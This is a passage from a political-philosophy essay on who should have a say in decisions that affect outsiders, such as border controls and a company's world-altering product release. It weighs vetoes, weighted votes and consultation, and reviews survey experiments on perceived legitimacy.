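David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that border controls prevent people from doing something, which need not undermine their autonomy. He concluded that the controls may restrict foreigners' freedom without entitling them to a democratic say. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, explains that, for Miller, a state that keeps a migrant out stops her from doing one specific thing and leaves her other options open. A man who locks his front door keeps a passer-by out, but he doesn't direct her life as a kidnapper would.

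Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, traces the dispute to different assumptions about legitimacy, coercion and autonomy. The main question is whether a threat of force invades someone's autonomy even when she has plenty of other good options. Miller's view is persuasive about a prosperous Canadian whom France refuses a work permit, but less so about someone with few options at home or people whom border guards have detained. *Dangerous Daydreams Political Philosophers and Immigration Control* (2024), a post on the Blog of the APA, objects that Miller's argument ignores how states actually enforce immigration controls, and cites the 2018 American policy of taking migrant children from the adults they were travelling with.

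That is certainly coercion, but it doesn't show that the same state coerces every person abroad. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. By that test, a resident who cannot leave presumably has a stronger claim than a traveller who can turn back.

### Should electorates still follow territory?

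Even if Miller is right about borders, subjection can extend well beyond a state. In Fung and Gray's collection, Goodin points out that states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency, committing piracy, or planning terrorism. Under the all-subjected principle, those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws.

Goodin argues against defining electorates by geography. People who live near each other tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more matters and with more certainty than people who live far apart, so it makes sense for them to share standing rules instead of bargaining over every dispute. In Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, which Goodin treats as nearly closed to the world, defining the electorate by proximity, affectedness or subjection would have given the same result. Today the three give different results.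 Goodin argues that proximity mattered only because it went with close dealings, so distant people who deal with us as closely should vote with us too. He would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone whom states affect or subject to their decisions beyond their borders could vote. This is more modest than his 2007 ideal of giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

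The political theorist Sarah Song argued in 2012 that both principles neglect the conditions democracy needs to work. Citizens need a state to secure the rights that make them political equals. They also need enough solidarity to take part, trust one another and accept defeat. If each issue, such as a fishing quota or a pipeline route, had a different electorate, voters would hardly know each other, and representatives would have no stable constituency to answer to. Song therefore thinks the demos should be the people of a territorial state.

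Goodin's higher tier would avoid the problem of changing electorates, but it would still need solidarity among a vast number of strangers. India holds elections with nearly a billion eligible voters who speak many languages, so size and diversity alone don't rule out such solidarity. But Indians have had a common state and decades of elections in which to develop it.

In another chapter of Fung and Gray's collection, Anna Stilz starts from self-determination. She thinks people govern themselves when they share a commitment to a political enterprise and to the way it settles disagreements, and when their institutions reflect this commitment. For example, she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even in favour of her own candidate. In her view, people could in principle govern themselves under a monarch if they freely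 accepted the arrangement and had a way to change it.

Stilz also argues that votes are not enough. Suppose that in 1945 the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany after a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes and the more numerous Americans won. Everyone subject to the annexation would have had a vote, yet it would not have been legitimate. Stilz would draw boundaries so that people can regard their institutions as their own, which may mean self-government for colonised peoples and more autonomy for alienated minorities. This is a powerful objection to merging peoples against their will, but a weaker one to Goodin's proposal, since Germans could have kept their own parliament and still voted with Americans on a few shared problems.

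Stilz accepts that a self-governing people may not significantly harm outsiders or threaten their essential rights. But she doubts that giving outsiders a vote is always the best protection. If factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians. An international commission that heard the Bolivians and let them appeal might protect them better. (Stilz would not call this a say, because it gives them no direct influence, but it is a say in the wider sense that includes a hearing.)

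### Power that nobody has used yet

The all-affected and all-subjected principles both look at what a decision does to people. Sean Gray, in his chapter of Fung and Gray's collection, argues that the relationship between the people matters too. Suppose the United States plans a law that would let its factories send heavy pollution into Canada, then drops the plan. No pollution reaches Canadians, but the American government could revive the plan whenever it liked. Gray calls this domination, in much the same sense as Pettit. A rejected suitor may be disappointed, but he is not dominated, because he can still run his own life.

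Gray's other complaint is usurpation, which happens when someone makes a decision that is equally yours and acts in your name without involving you. He imagines a benevolent technocrat who follows every rule and serves everyone's interests. People would probably defer to her if she asked, but she never asks. Gray thinks that rights and safeguards short of a vote may be enough to end domination, but that only an equal say in the decision can answer a complaint of usurpation.

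Gray's account explains better than either principle why people might want a say before anything has happened to them. But it may also greatly expand the demos, since any powerful country can hurt its weaker neighbours. How far the demos expands depends largely on which checks make such power no longer arbitrary.

### Valentini's case against a general principle

Valentini thinks it is a mistake to look for a general principle of who should decide. She regards democracy as a set of institutions that people value for the sake of other things, such as equality, stability and respect for rights. In her view, who should decide within a given practice depends on which feasible arrangement best serves the values at stake there.

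She tests this on two votes in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her. She could leave Britain, and later did, but she doubted that anyone could escape the effects of a Trump presidency. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. If being affected were what counted, her exclusion from the American election should have troubled her at least as much.

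Valentini doubts that subjection explains the difference. She could be punished for stealing in either Britain or America, she argues, and living in Britain only made British law more likely to affect her. This somewhat oversimplifies, because British law also required her, as a resident, to do many things that American law did not, such as pay tax. But Valentini didn't mind being unable to vote in British general elections, even though subjection would give her just as strong a claim to vote in them.

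She explains her reactions partly by pointing out that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote in the referendum, whereas letting the whole world vote for the American president would be unworkable. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship would protect her rights there, and British voters were changing those terms without her. She admits this second point is arguable, since every member state had a right to leave. One person's reactions to two votes are weak evidence against a principle, but the example shows that a broken expectation can give someone a complaint that neither principle covers.

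### A technology that commands nobody

The company's release is a hard case for these views because it involves no orders or threats. The bookkeeper abroad is still allowed to keep accounts for a living, but soon nobody will pay her to do it.

This gives her no claim to a say in the release on either reading of the all-subjected principle. At most she can claim a say in the laws behind it. The company's country might threaten to prosecute her if she broke into its servers to stop the release, and on Abizadeh's definition that threat could subject her to coercion even if she would never try. But a foreigner the product did not affect would have the same claim, so the threat does not account for her complaint. Abizadeh relies on coercion because it is enough for his argument about borders, and he leaves open whether other kinds of power also need justifying.

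A defender can accept this result. The bookkeeper, like the shopkeeper, may be owed retraining or compensation, and she doesn't need a vote to receive either. This seems right for many products. But under this test, she would have a claim to a say in a decree that banned paid bookkeeping and none in a product that made it impossible to earn a living from it, although she would lose her trade either way. A government could avoid consulting her by subsidising the product instead of issuing the decree. The two cases still differ, because her clients choose to buy the product, while the decree would give them no choice. That difference matters less when a technology changes something nobody can decline, such as the security of every country. Being subject to a decision is therefore a good reason to be given a say in it, but people shouldn't be denied one just because they are only affected.

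In *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, Perry would regulate social power whether or not force backs it. By social power he means the ability to make others act differently because of shared beliefs. He treats social norms as "decisions by accretion". Suppose banks come to see hand-kept accounts as careless and stop lending to firms that use them. Perry could say that the bookkeeper should have had some influence over this norm. But nobody in particular decided on it, so it is hard to know whom she should have been able to question.

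On Song's view, the bookkeeper should turn to her own government, which could ban the product, tax it or negotiate with the company's country. This is adequate if her government can control how the product affects her. If her government is too weak, or the effects cross borders whatever it does, her vote gives her influence over people who can't protect her. That counts against making the state the only place where people have a say, though Song may still be right that a world electorate would work badly.

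Goodin's higher tier would let the bookkeeper vote on the rules for such releases, but billions of people who wanted cheaper accounts might outvote her. Stilz would ask whether the release violated a duty of justice to outsiders. The company might be within its rights if bookkeepers merely lost customers, but a court or oversight body should be able to restrain it if the release threatened people's essential rights. This approach could protect a small minority better than a vote would. However, someone would first have to decide whether destroying a trade is an injustice or only a misfortune, which is much of what the bookkeeper and the company disagree about.

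On Gray's account, the bookkeeper's complaint could begin as soon as the company can release the product at will, and would remain even if the managers decided to keep it in the laboratory. A law requiring them to seek independent approval might reduce the domination without giving her a vote. Usurpation is harder to show because the company doesn't claim to act for her, though it might be present if the product depended on records that bookkeepers were forced to supply. Gray would also have to distinguish the company from a rival shopkeeper, who can open when he likes. The best answer is probably that nobody can move away from a change that reaches everywhere, whereas a shopkeeper who faces a new rival can move to another street, and his council can limit where shops open.

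Valentini's approach would allow different answers for different products. A worldwide ballot isn't feasible, but the company could invite objections from bookkeepers' associations, or governments could require the company to get their approval before releasing anything that would alter every country's security. This flexibility helps where general principles seem to include too many people or too few. But someone has to weigh the values and judge what is feasible, and unless another body can overrule the company's managers, they will decide how many outsiders they were obliged to ask.

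## How much say should the affected have?

If an independent body ruled that the company owed bookkeepers abroad a say in its release, it would still have to decide what kind. It might only require the company to warn them, or it might allow any one of them to stop the product for good. The options between these extremes are a hearing, a right to a reasoned answer, a seat for a representative, an equal vote, and a vote that counts for more when the voter has more at stake.

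### From notice to veto

Giving notice means telling people about a plan while they can still act on the information. With a year's warning, the bookkeeper could retrain, sell her practice while somebody still wanted it, or write to her government. The company loses little except secrecy by giving notice. She can hardly use any other right without notice, though notice alone gives her no say in the decision.

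A hearing lets a bookkeeper correct what a company's managers believe about her work. But hearings take time, and no company can hear four billion people. Most consultations rely on volunteers, and Warren points out that this can favour well-organised groups and business interests. Some agencies instead choose a near-random sample of the affected public. That might include bookkeepers who belong to no association, but nearly all the people affected would still go unheard.

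A right to a reasoned answer makes it harder for managers to sit through a hearing and ignore what people said. When American federal agencies propose a rule, they normally have to publish it, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike the rule down if they don't. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, cites this "notice-and-comment" procedure as some guide to how institutions might settle disputes over who may take part. The procedure causes delay, and lawyers may write the answers mainly to protect the rule in court.

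Representation helps people who have no time to follow a company's plans, but representatives may answer to somebody else. Fung describes a study in which leaders of international charities said they should be accountable to the people they served, among others, but that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members.

An equal vote gives the bookkeeper the same formal power as everyone else, and she doesn't have to prove how much she could lose. But someone who would save a few cents on an invoice can cancel out her vote. A weighted vote would protect her better, although somebody would have to measure each voter's stake and tell most voters that their votes counted for less. A veto would protect her completely, but it would also let her impose her refusal on everyone else.

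These rights cannot be strictly ranked. The bookkeeper might do better with a hearing before a tribunal that could halt the release than with one vote among four billion.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the choice affects her interests, meaning how well her life goes and not just how much money she has. Strong feelings about the choice are not enough to give her a stake. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it is reasonable to assume in national elections. People with no stake get no power, and someone who has the only stake decides alone. They use this last case to explain individual rights, such as the right to decide what to believe.

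Suppose ten shopkeepers and two bookkeepers vote on whether their town should adopt the company's software. Each shopkeeper would gain 1 unit of well-being, and each bookkeeper would lose 8.

| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal votes** | 10 | 2 | Passes |
| **Votes weighted by stake** | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 8 = 16 | Fails |

The weighted vote rejects a measure that would cause a net loss of 6 units. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result of this kind. In a choice between options x and y, each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where I(x) measures how well that person's interests fare under x, and f converts this into moral importance. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f(I) wins.

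If f is a straight line, the option with the most total well-being wins. If f flattens out as people become better off, a gain to a poor person counts for more than the same gain to a rich one. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. For instance, if the shopkeepers were so poor that each unit they gained counted double, the software would win by 20 to 16. The weighted rule also avoids the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority voting, where one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

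They also argue from equal respect and autonomy. Giving everyone the same power over a decision that barely touches most of them shows little respect for the few whose lives it would change. And people control their own lives better if they have more power over the decisions that matter most to them.

Officials who know everyone's stakes may still need a vote to pick the best option, because they can know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers. They may be sure that a new road matters a great deal to people living along the route but not know whether those people would rather have quiet or a faster trip to work.

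The result depends heavily on who measures the stakes. Suppose the shopkeepers hired an assessor who judged that the bookkeepers would soon find other work and lose only 4 units each. The software would then win by 10 to 8. At 5 units each the two sides would tie, so both would have reason to dispute the estimate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take the measure of stakes from a theory of justice, but people who disagree about the software may also disagree about justice.

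The result also depends on people voting for their own interests. If one bookkeeper believed a misleading advertisement and voted for the software, it would win by 18 to 8. With equal votes, her mistake would only change the count from 10–2 to 11–1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey worry less about people who vote for the common good, because they expect those votes to strengthen support for the better option. This is plausible if shopkeepers sympathise with the bookkeepers. But a bookkeeper who saw ten people gaining and only two losing might sacrifice her own interests for a measure that did more harm than good.

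Abstention can have the same effect as weighting votes, because people with little at stake may not bother to vote. In this town, though, two equal votes could defeat the software only if nine of the ten shopkeepers abstained.

### Rival ways to weight votes

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that anyone who accepts the all-affected principle should weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. They take the principle for granted and ask what it implies if its purpose is to protect personal autonomy. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each person supports a different proposal, which matters enormously to her, and opposes the other two, which matter only slightly to her. With equal votes, all three proposals lose two to one. If each person's stake in her own proposal is greater than the other two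 people's combined stakes in it, weighted votes pass all three, and everyone gets what matters most to her.

On this view, a person's weight in one decision does not depend on her weight in any other. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among the decisions that affect them. Otherwise, they argue, people with more property would get more votes, which would defeat the point of democratic equality.

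Angell and Huseby reply with an example about Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and begin to care about Australian border rules. If the aim is to equalise power over the world, Albert's vote in Australia should count for less than Brita's, because France is already more powerful than Sweden. He would then have less say than Brita over a matter that affects them equally. This is a good objection to equalising power for its own sake, but it doesn't remove the worry about property.

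Angell and Huseby reply that people without property also have strong interests, for example in housing or a clean environment. A poor community that would lose a site central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who would lose money on one of many investments. Angell and Huseby also think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, but they accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. In the company's case, its owners could claim large stakes in the release, and the scheme would have to count those stakes.

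They also reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's use of a theory of justice to set the weights. Disadvantaged voters might use their heavier votes to support unjust policies. More importantly, people disagree about what justice requires, and a voting rule that builds in one answer decides that question for them. This second objection is persuasive. They also object that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, two equally well-off people would have equal votes even if the decision mattered hugely to one and barely to the other. This objection is unpersuasive because the formula weights the difference that the decision makes, so the second person's vote would have almost no weight.

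Either scheme would require an official body to collect a great deal of information about people's lives, which Angell and Huseby acknowledge might intrude on privacy. Fung and Gray describe a simpler version, in which everyone affected beyond some threshold gets an equal vote. In the town, whoever sets the threshold decides the outcome. At 1 unit, all twelve people vote and the software wins by 10 to 2, but at 2 units only the bookkeepers vote and it loses by 2 to 0.

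### Influence without a ballot

Warren finds the reasoning behind proportional power compelling but thinks unequal votes would not work. Citizens regard equal votes as a sign of equal moral worth, and it is hard to see how they could agree on unequal shares. He would keep political rights equal and let people's influence vary with how they use them. For example, every citizen may campaign about schools, but usually it is parents who join the parent-teacher association. People similarly choose when to protest or go to court.

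This makes people's say somewhat proportional to their stakes without anyone having to measure those stakes. But Warren admits that people with more money and education find such rights easier to use. Many of these rights also depend on a state that enforces them. The bookkeeper could join a protest against the foreign company, but she might have no right to take it to court.

Fung argues that a person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if it makes decisions that "regularly or deeply" affect her important interests. This covers companies, charities and foreign governments as well as her own government. Who is entitled to influence an organisation changes as its effects change, so a company that begins to affect bookkeepers abroad in this way must give them influence too.

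For Fung, people influence a decision whenever their interests or preferences have some causal effect on it, even if they do nothing. He illustrates this with four ways in which workers can influence their wages:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The worker bargains with her employer | Welfare benefits make her less dependent on the job |
| **Indirect** | She votes for a politician who enacts a minimum wage | She lives in a community with strong norms in favour of workers |

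The wider definition makes the principle much more practical, because nobody could vote on the policies of every organisation that affects them. Any one of the four can satisfy the principle, though Fung expects popular control will usually need a mix.

But passive influence would do little for the bookkeeper. Welfare benefits help workers because employers who need those workers must offer more when they can afford to leave. The company doesn't need the bookkeeper, so benefits would reduce her loss but give its managers no reason to change the release. Fung also warns that influence falls short of democratic control. Subjects have some influence over a dictator who avoids unpopular measures for fear of a revolt, but their country is far from democratic. Fung finds it natural to distribute influence in proportion to how much people are affected, but leaves open how to do this and how much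 influence is enough.

### When everyone must consent

A person who votes against a measure and loses has had a say in it, but she has not consented to it. Consent is permission that only she can give, so requiring it would let her block the measure. Bob, the patient who didn't want surgery, was entitled to block it. He had nearly all the stake in the decision, so on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle his proportional share of power was close to a veto.

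The same veto is far out of proportion when a decision affects billions of people, because any one of them could block it, however small their stake. If the release affected four billion people and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be only about 2 per cent. Real refusals would be far more common, if only because some people object to almost anything. Guerrero notes in *Power Inversion Democracy* that requiring everyone to agree endangers people's ability to do anything together.

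Vetoes also attract people who want to buy them. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single member could end a session and void everything it had passed, and foreign governments paid members to do so.

Even when people reach an agreement, a rule of consent may favour those who need the agreement least. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (Christiano 2024) explains that a worker may go hungry without a job, while the employer can wait for another applicant. The employer has less at stake and so can hold out for better terms. This gives more power to the party with less at stake, when proportionality requires the opposite.

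Not acting also affects people. If the company withholds its product, small shops will go on paying for bookkeeping that they can barely afford, and nobody will have asked for their consent to that. If both releasing and withholding the product needed everyone's consent, the company could rightfully do neither, yet it must do one or the other. A rule of unanimous consent therefore has to exempt one option, usually leaving things as they are. There are reasons to favour that option, since people have built their lives around present conditions and harming someone often seems worse than failing to help. But these are arguments about harm and rights, which a defender of the veto has to make separately. (Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight raises the same difficulty, because both doing it and refraining would affect everyone.)

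A veto is easier to defend when it covers something narrower. If the company wanted to train its product on a bookkeeper's private files, she could refuse without stopping anyone else from supplying theirs.

### Supermajorities, states and compensation

Under a supermajority rule, such as a two-thirds requirement, no single person can block a decision. The rule protects large minorities but not small ones with a lot to lose. In the town's vote, the software would have 83 per cent support, enough to pass even under a four-fifths rule. Like the veto, a supermajority rule favours leaving things as they are.

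One might object that it treats voters unequally, because a minority can defeat a majority. Abizadeh's related argument about federalism, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, suggests a reply. He argues that institutions that limit majorities can still be democratic, since majority rule can itself conflict with political equality. He is especially concerned with persistent minorities, because people who lose vote after vote may have much less power than their equal votes suggest. A region that lost its main trade to one product after another might be in this position, but bookkeepers who lost a single vote would not.

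Delegated consent replaces billions of individual decisions with those of about two hundred governments. Unanimity among them is difficult but possible. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in hair spray. The treaty gave countries a strong reason to join by limiting trade with those that didn't. The bookkeeper's government could also bargain with the company's country on her behalf, which she could not do alone.

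But a government can consent to the release while most of its citizens oppose it, or give up bookkeepers' interests to win concessions for farmers. Giving each state one veto also gives a country of twelve thousand people as much power as one of more than a billion. Christiano thinks a state's say should reflect the combined stakes of its people, but he does not offer a full method for adding them up. In his example of climate talks, the average Bangladeshi has much more to lose from a failure to agree than the average American, so proportionality would give Bangladesh more say per person. Under a rule of consent, however, the United States has the stronger position because it can more easily do without an agreement.

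Compensation can turn some opponents into supporters. If each bookkeeper in the town stood to lose 4 units, and well-being could be transferred like money, every shopkeeper could give up 0.8 units and still be 0.2 better off. The bookkeepers would then lose nothing, so everyone could agree. But if each bookkeeper had a veto, either might hold out for a larger share of the gains. When each bookkeeper stands to lose 8 units, the shopkeepers cannot cover the losses even if they hand over everything they gain, which is a good reason to reject the software.

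Economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, but that doesn't help the bookkeeper unless someone actually pays her. Even then, the money may not replace work she valued for its own sake. If the company alone decides who qualifies for its fund and how much they get, she has no say in the compensation either.

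## Do people accept decisions more readily when those affected were heard?

Political scientists have tested this by describing a decision to people, varying who took part in it, and asking how fair or acceptable it seems. These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, so they can't show who has a right to a say. But the results matter to anyone who hopes that being heard will help people accept a decision they dislike.

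People generally think better of a process if the public took part in it. This makes them only slightly more willing to accept the result, and getting the result they wanted usually matters much more.

### A fairer process, but little more acceptance

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, surveyed 2,083 South Korean adults about two imaginary local decisions, one to spend more on a public park and one to merge schools. Some respondents read that the authorities had decided without public participation, and others that they had consulted a citizens' forum. Everyone rated how legitimate, fair and appropriate the process was. For both decisions, ratings were higher with the forum, by a statistically significant margin. This was true of people who opposed the policy as well as those who supported it. The forum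 made little difference to people with a fairly good opinion of political elites, but very few respondents had one.

Kim and colleagues note that they measured views of the process, not acceptance of the policy, and that the decisions were about other places. A person can approve of how another town decided to close a school and still oppose closing the school in her own town.

They contrast their results with 28 Swedish experiments that Peter Esaiasson and three colleagues published in 2019. The Swedish team asked people both how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. Some experiments used imaginary cases, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and usually varied the result as well as the procedure. Others gave high-school classes an average of about $290 each to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party.

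The table shows four of the experiments, with effects in points on a 100-point scale. An asterisk marks effects statistically distinguishable from zero.

| What the researchers varied | People | Effect of procedure on fairness | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of a favourable outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts (religious symbols) | 312 | 28.5* | 9.7* | 39.7* |
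| Referendum instead of elected council (begging ban) | 1,001 | 12.3* | 2.4 | 41.6* |
| Discussion before experts decide (class money) | 118 | 16.6* | 1.5 | 17.7* |
| Discussion before a class vote (class money) | 96 | −3.8 | 1.4 | 36.4* |

In the first experiment, holding a referendum raised fairness ratings by 28.5 points. Each extra point of fairness was associated with about 0.38 points more acceptance, so the improvement in fairness accounts for about 10.8 points of acceptance. A small effect in the opposite direction reduces the total gain to 9.7 points, so acceptance rose only about a third as much as perceived fairness. The 0.38 estimate may be too high, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign feelings of fairness, and people who already accept a decision may rate the process as fairer.

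In all 27 main experiments, a favourable outcome significantly raised acceptance, while the procedure did so in only seven. Some of the procedural differences were minor, such as whether a vote was secret or open, and most of the comparisons were between procedures that many people would consider decent. In one of the seven, the experimenters made some classes vote again when they didn't like the first result. Classes whose first vote stood were 13.5 points more willing to accept the decision. The results therefore don't show that a government could rig its votes without losing acceptance.

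### Why winning matters so much

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from two survey experiments with the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable if it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. In *The Legitimacy of Collective Decisions*, a conference paper, Arnesen describes a two-by-two design that varies whether people can influence a decision and whether they like the result. He expected both to matter, but the outcome to matter more. *Matter of Life or Death*, an experiment with 1,243 people in Finland, found that the outcome mattered most to how people judged a parliamentary decision on euthanasia, though they also judged it more favourably when experts and citizens were involved.

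Arnesen interprets his results as support for "stealth democracy", the view that citizens would prefer to be involved in politics as little as possible. Kim and colleagues think their results are compatible with this view. People may want the public to have a chance to take part without wanting to spend their own time on it.

These experiments count an outcome as favourable if the person preferred it for any reason, so they don't show that people are merely selfish. Someone who could easily pay a road charge may oppose it because it would hurt poor drivers. If she thinks the charge is unjust, a well-run referendum gives her no reason to think otherwise, though it may give her a reason to obey.

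People also see a procedure as fairer when they get the outcome they wanted. In the Swedish experiment on religious symbols, people who got their way rated the process 19.6 points fairer than those who didn't, and a similar effect appeared in 25 of the 27 main experiments. This makes surveys taken after a real decision hard to interpret. If bookkeepers called the company's process unfair and its customers called it fair, their answers might mainly reflect who had lost and who had gained.

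The Swedish team studied reactions to single decisions, and accepts that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years. A government that makes hundreds of decisions could benefit from that trust even if no single decision became much easier to accept. The company may benefit less, because it is releasing one product to people who may never deal with it again.

### Does it matter whom officials consult?

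In most of these experiments, the people taking part are voters or citizens in general. Kevins (2022), in *Input from Whom?*, comes closer to the all-affected principle. He asked Americans about an imaginary bill to raise income tax on the poorest quarter of earners and cut it for everyone else. Respondents read that the bill had passed or failed, and that their representatives had done one of four things:

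- consulted nobody explicitly
- used polls that gave all constituents equal weight
- given special weight to people interested enough to attend a town-hall meeting
- given special weight to people whom the bill would affect most.

Giving constituents explicit influence changed how responsive the representatives seemed, as Kevins expected, but its effects on acceptance were more mixed. Where the procedure made a difference, people who disliked the result minded it less and people who liked it were less pleased. An average can hide these opposite effects. If consultation made the losers 5 points more accepting and an equal number of winners 5 points less accepting, the average would not change, even though officials may care most about the losers' reaction.

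Kevins notes that people may think those affected by a decision deserve more influence because they have more at stake, or less because their self-interest conflicts with everyone else's. People could disagree about bookkeepers for the same reasons. But the affected taxpayers in his study were also constituents, and could vote against their representatives at the next election.

*Unequal inequalities?* (Christensen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2022) examines unequal participation in Finland. In the first survey, 324 people rated the importance of equality in political participation at 8.6 out of 10 on average, second only to free and fair elections. To check that people weren't just giving the respectable answer, the researchers also showed them a list of norms and asked only how many were essential to democracy. Half the respondents had "equal participation for citizens" on their list, and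 the others had violence against the opposition in its place. The average count was 4.08 with equal participation and 3.13 without it. If nobody thought violence was essential, the difference implies that about 95 per cent counted equal participation.

The second survey asked 840 other people to imagine a referendum or discussion forum open to all Finns. The scenarios varied in whether most participants were men or women, and whether most had a basic education or a university degree. Legitimacy ratings were about 5 points lower out of 100 when most participants were men. Education made no significant difference, nor did it matter whether participants had voted or only given advice.

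This is weaker evidence about exclusion than it may seem, because everyone in the story had a chance to take part. The researchers varied who turned up, not who was allowed in. They also compared a male majority with a female majority and had no balanced group, so the 5-point difference could show that people object to men's overrepresentation, that they like seeing more women take part, or both.

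Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, found in Britain, the United States and Germany that consulting interest groups raised perceived legitimacy less when some types of group took part more than others. A company that heard from software firms but hardly any bookkeepers might have this problem.

In *Political exclusion and support for democratic innovations*, van der Does and Kantorowicz (2022) tested whether people whom politics tends to leave out care most about inclusion. They asked 3,246 Dutch people to compare imaginary schemes that let residents decide how to spend €50,000 on their neighbourhood. Women, members of ethnic minorities and people with less education rated the schemes slightly higher, by between 0.05 and 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. But people who felt strongly that they had no influence on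 politics paid less attention than others to how a scheme worked and what it would fund, perhaps because they doubted that any design would give them real influence.

How much influence people want is a separate matter. *Shifting the power balance?* reports a survey of 2,205 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, about who should decide what to do with an abandoned school building. Respondents considered all the participatory options more legitimate than leaving the decision to elected representatives, and most strongly favoured a joint decision by citizens and the government.

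### Heard and then ignored

A hearing may do harm if it changes nothing. Someone might accept a decision she dislikes if she never expected a say in it, but be furious if she had spent a day preparing evidence that nobody used. Psychologists call this the frustration effect.

The experiments described here give only indirect evidence about it. Esaiasson and two of the same colleagues found in 2017 that politicians gained more by listening to citizens and explaining a decision than by following majority opinion. But this worked only if citizens believed the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the policy were reluctant to believe they had. The bookkeeper may therefore conclude that her hearing was a sham even if the managers took it seriously. A written answer showing what they had changed because of her might help, but a thank-you message probably would not.

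Among the Swedish students whose money experts controlled, those who could discuss the choice beforehand thought the process was fairer and were about as willing as the others to accept the result. There was no sign of a backlash, but nobody had told these students that the experts had dismissed their views. To test for a backlash, researchers would need to compare people who were not heard, people whose objections were politely refused, and people whose objections led to a change.

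The same result suggests an opposite danger, that empty consultation might work. The discussion made the process seem fairer although the students still had no vote. A company could likewise hold a friendly meeting to seem more legitimate without giving outsiders a real say in its decisions.

### An experiment that would separate dissent from inclusion

None of these experiments varies both openness to dissent and inclusion of those affected. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam come fairly close, since they studied both deliberation and direct voting in small groups. According to Kim and colleagues, people rated decisions as more legitimate when they could deliberate and vote than when they could do neither. But openness to dissent requires much more than letting people discuss a choice with classmates, because objectors must also face no penalty and get an answer.

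A suitable experiment could describe the company's release in four ways:

| | Only employees vote | Employees and bookkeepers abroad vote |
|---|---|---|
| **The company punishes criticism** | Neither | Inclusion only |
| **Voters can object safely and get answers** | Openness only | Both |

Every version includes a vote, so any difference would come from who votes and whether they can object. The researchers should also randomise whether the company releases the product, since the outcome is likely to matter a lot. They should recruit bookkeepers as well as people who would benefit, and ask separately whether the process was fair, whether the company had the right to decide, and whether the respondent would accept the result or sign a petition against it.

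The most interesting result would be how openness and a vote combine. People would seem to regard both as necessary if openness raised ratings only when bookkeepers could vote, and to treat one as a partial substitute for the other if it raised ratings most when bookkeepers had no vote. The Swedish classroom experiments offer weak evidence of substitution, since discussion made a decision by experts seem fairer but did not make a vote seem any fairer. The evidence is weak because the two experiments were small and the researchers assigned whole classes to each procedure.

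Testing this properly would take a large sample. If ratings out of 100 had a standard deviation of 25, researchers would need about 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect of inclusion. They would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting that openness added 5 points more in one column of the table than in the other. Of the experiments above, only the Dutch one had that many.

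### When the public crosses a border

All these experiments concern decisions within a country, but the company's release reaches people under other governments. *Does multilevel government increase legitimacy?* offers a partial comparison. In its survey, 1,855 Norwegians said how willing they would be to accept the closure of a school or college in their municipality if municipal, county or national government decided on it. People who favoured decentralisation were more willing to accept national decisions if lower levels of government had been involved. By analogy, the bookkeeper might accept the release more readily if her own government had taken part. But Norwegians elect all three levels of government, whereas she has no vote in the company's country.

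A direct test could use a case like Barsebäck, the Swedish nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. Researchers could tell some people in each country that Sweden had decided alone, others that it had consulted Denmark, and others that it had given Denmark a vote, then compare their reactions. Danes might view the decision more favorably if Denmark had a vote, while Swedes might resent the interference.

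Suppose that letting Danes vote on a decision raised acceptance by 10 points among 6 million Danes and lowered it by 4 points among 10 million Swedes. A survey of Swedes alone would show a 4-point loss, but a representative survey of both populations would show a gain of 1.25 points. Researchers would have to decide whose opinion counted before they could say whether including the Danes had made the decision more acceptable.

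## What is wrong with deploying a world-affecting technology on one's own authority?

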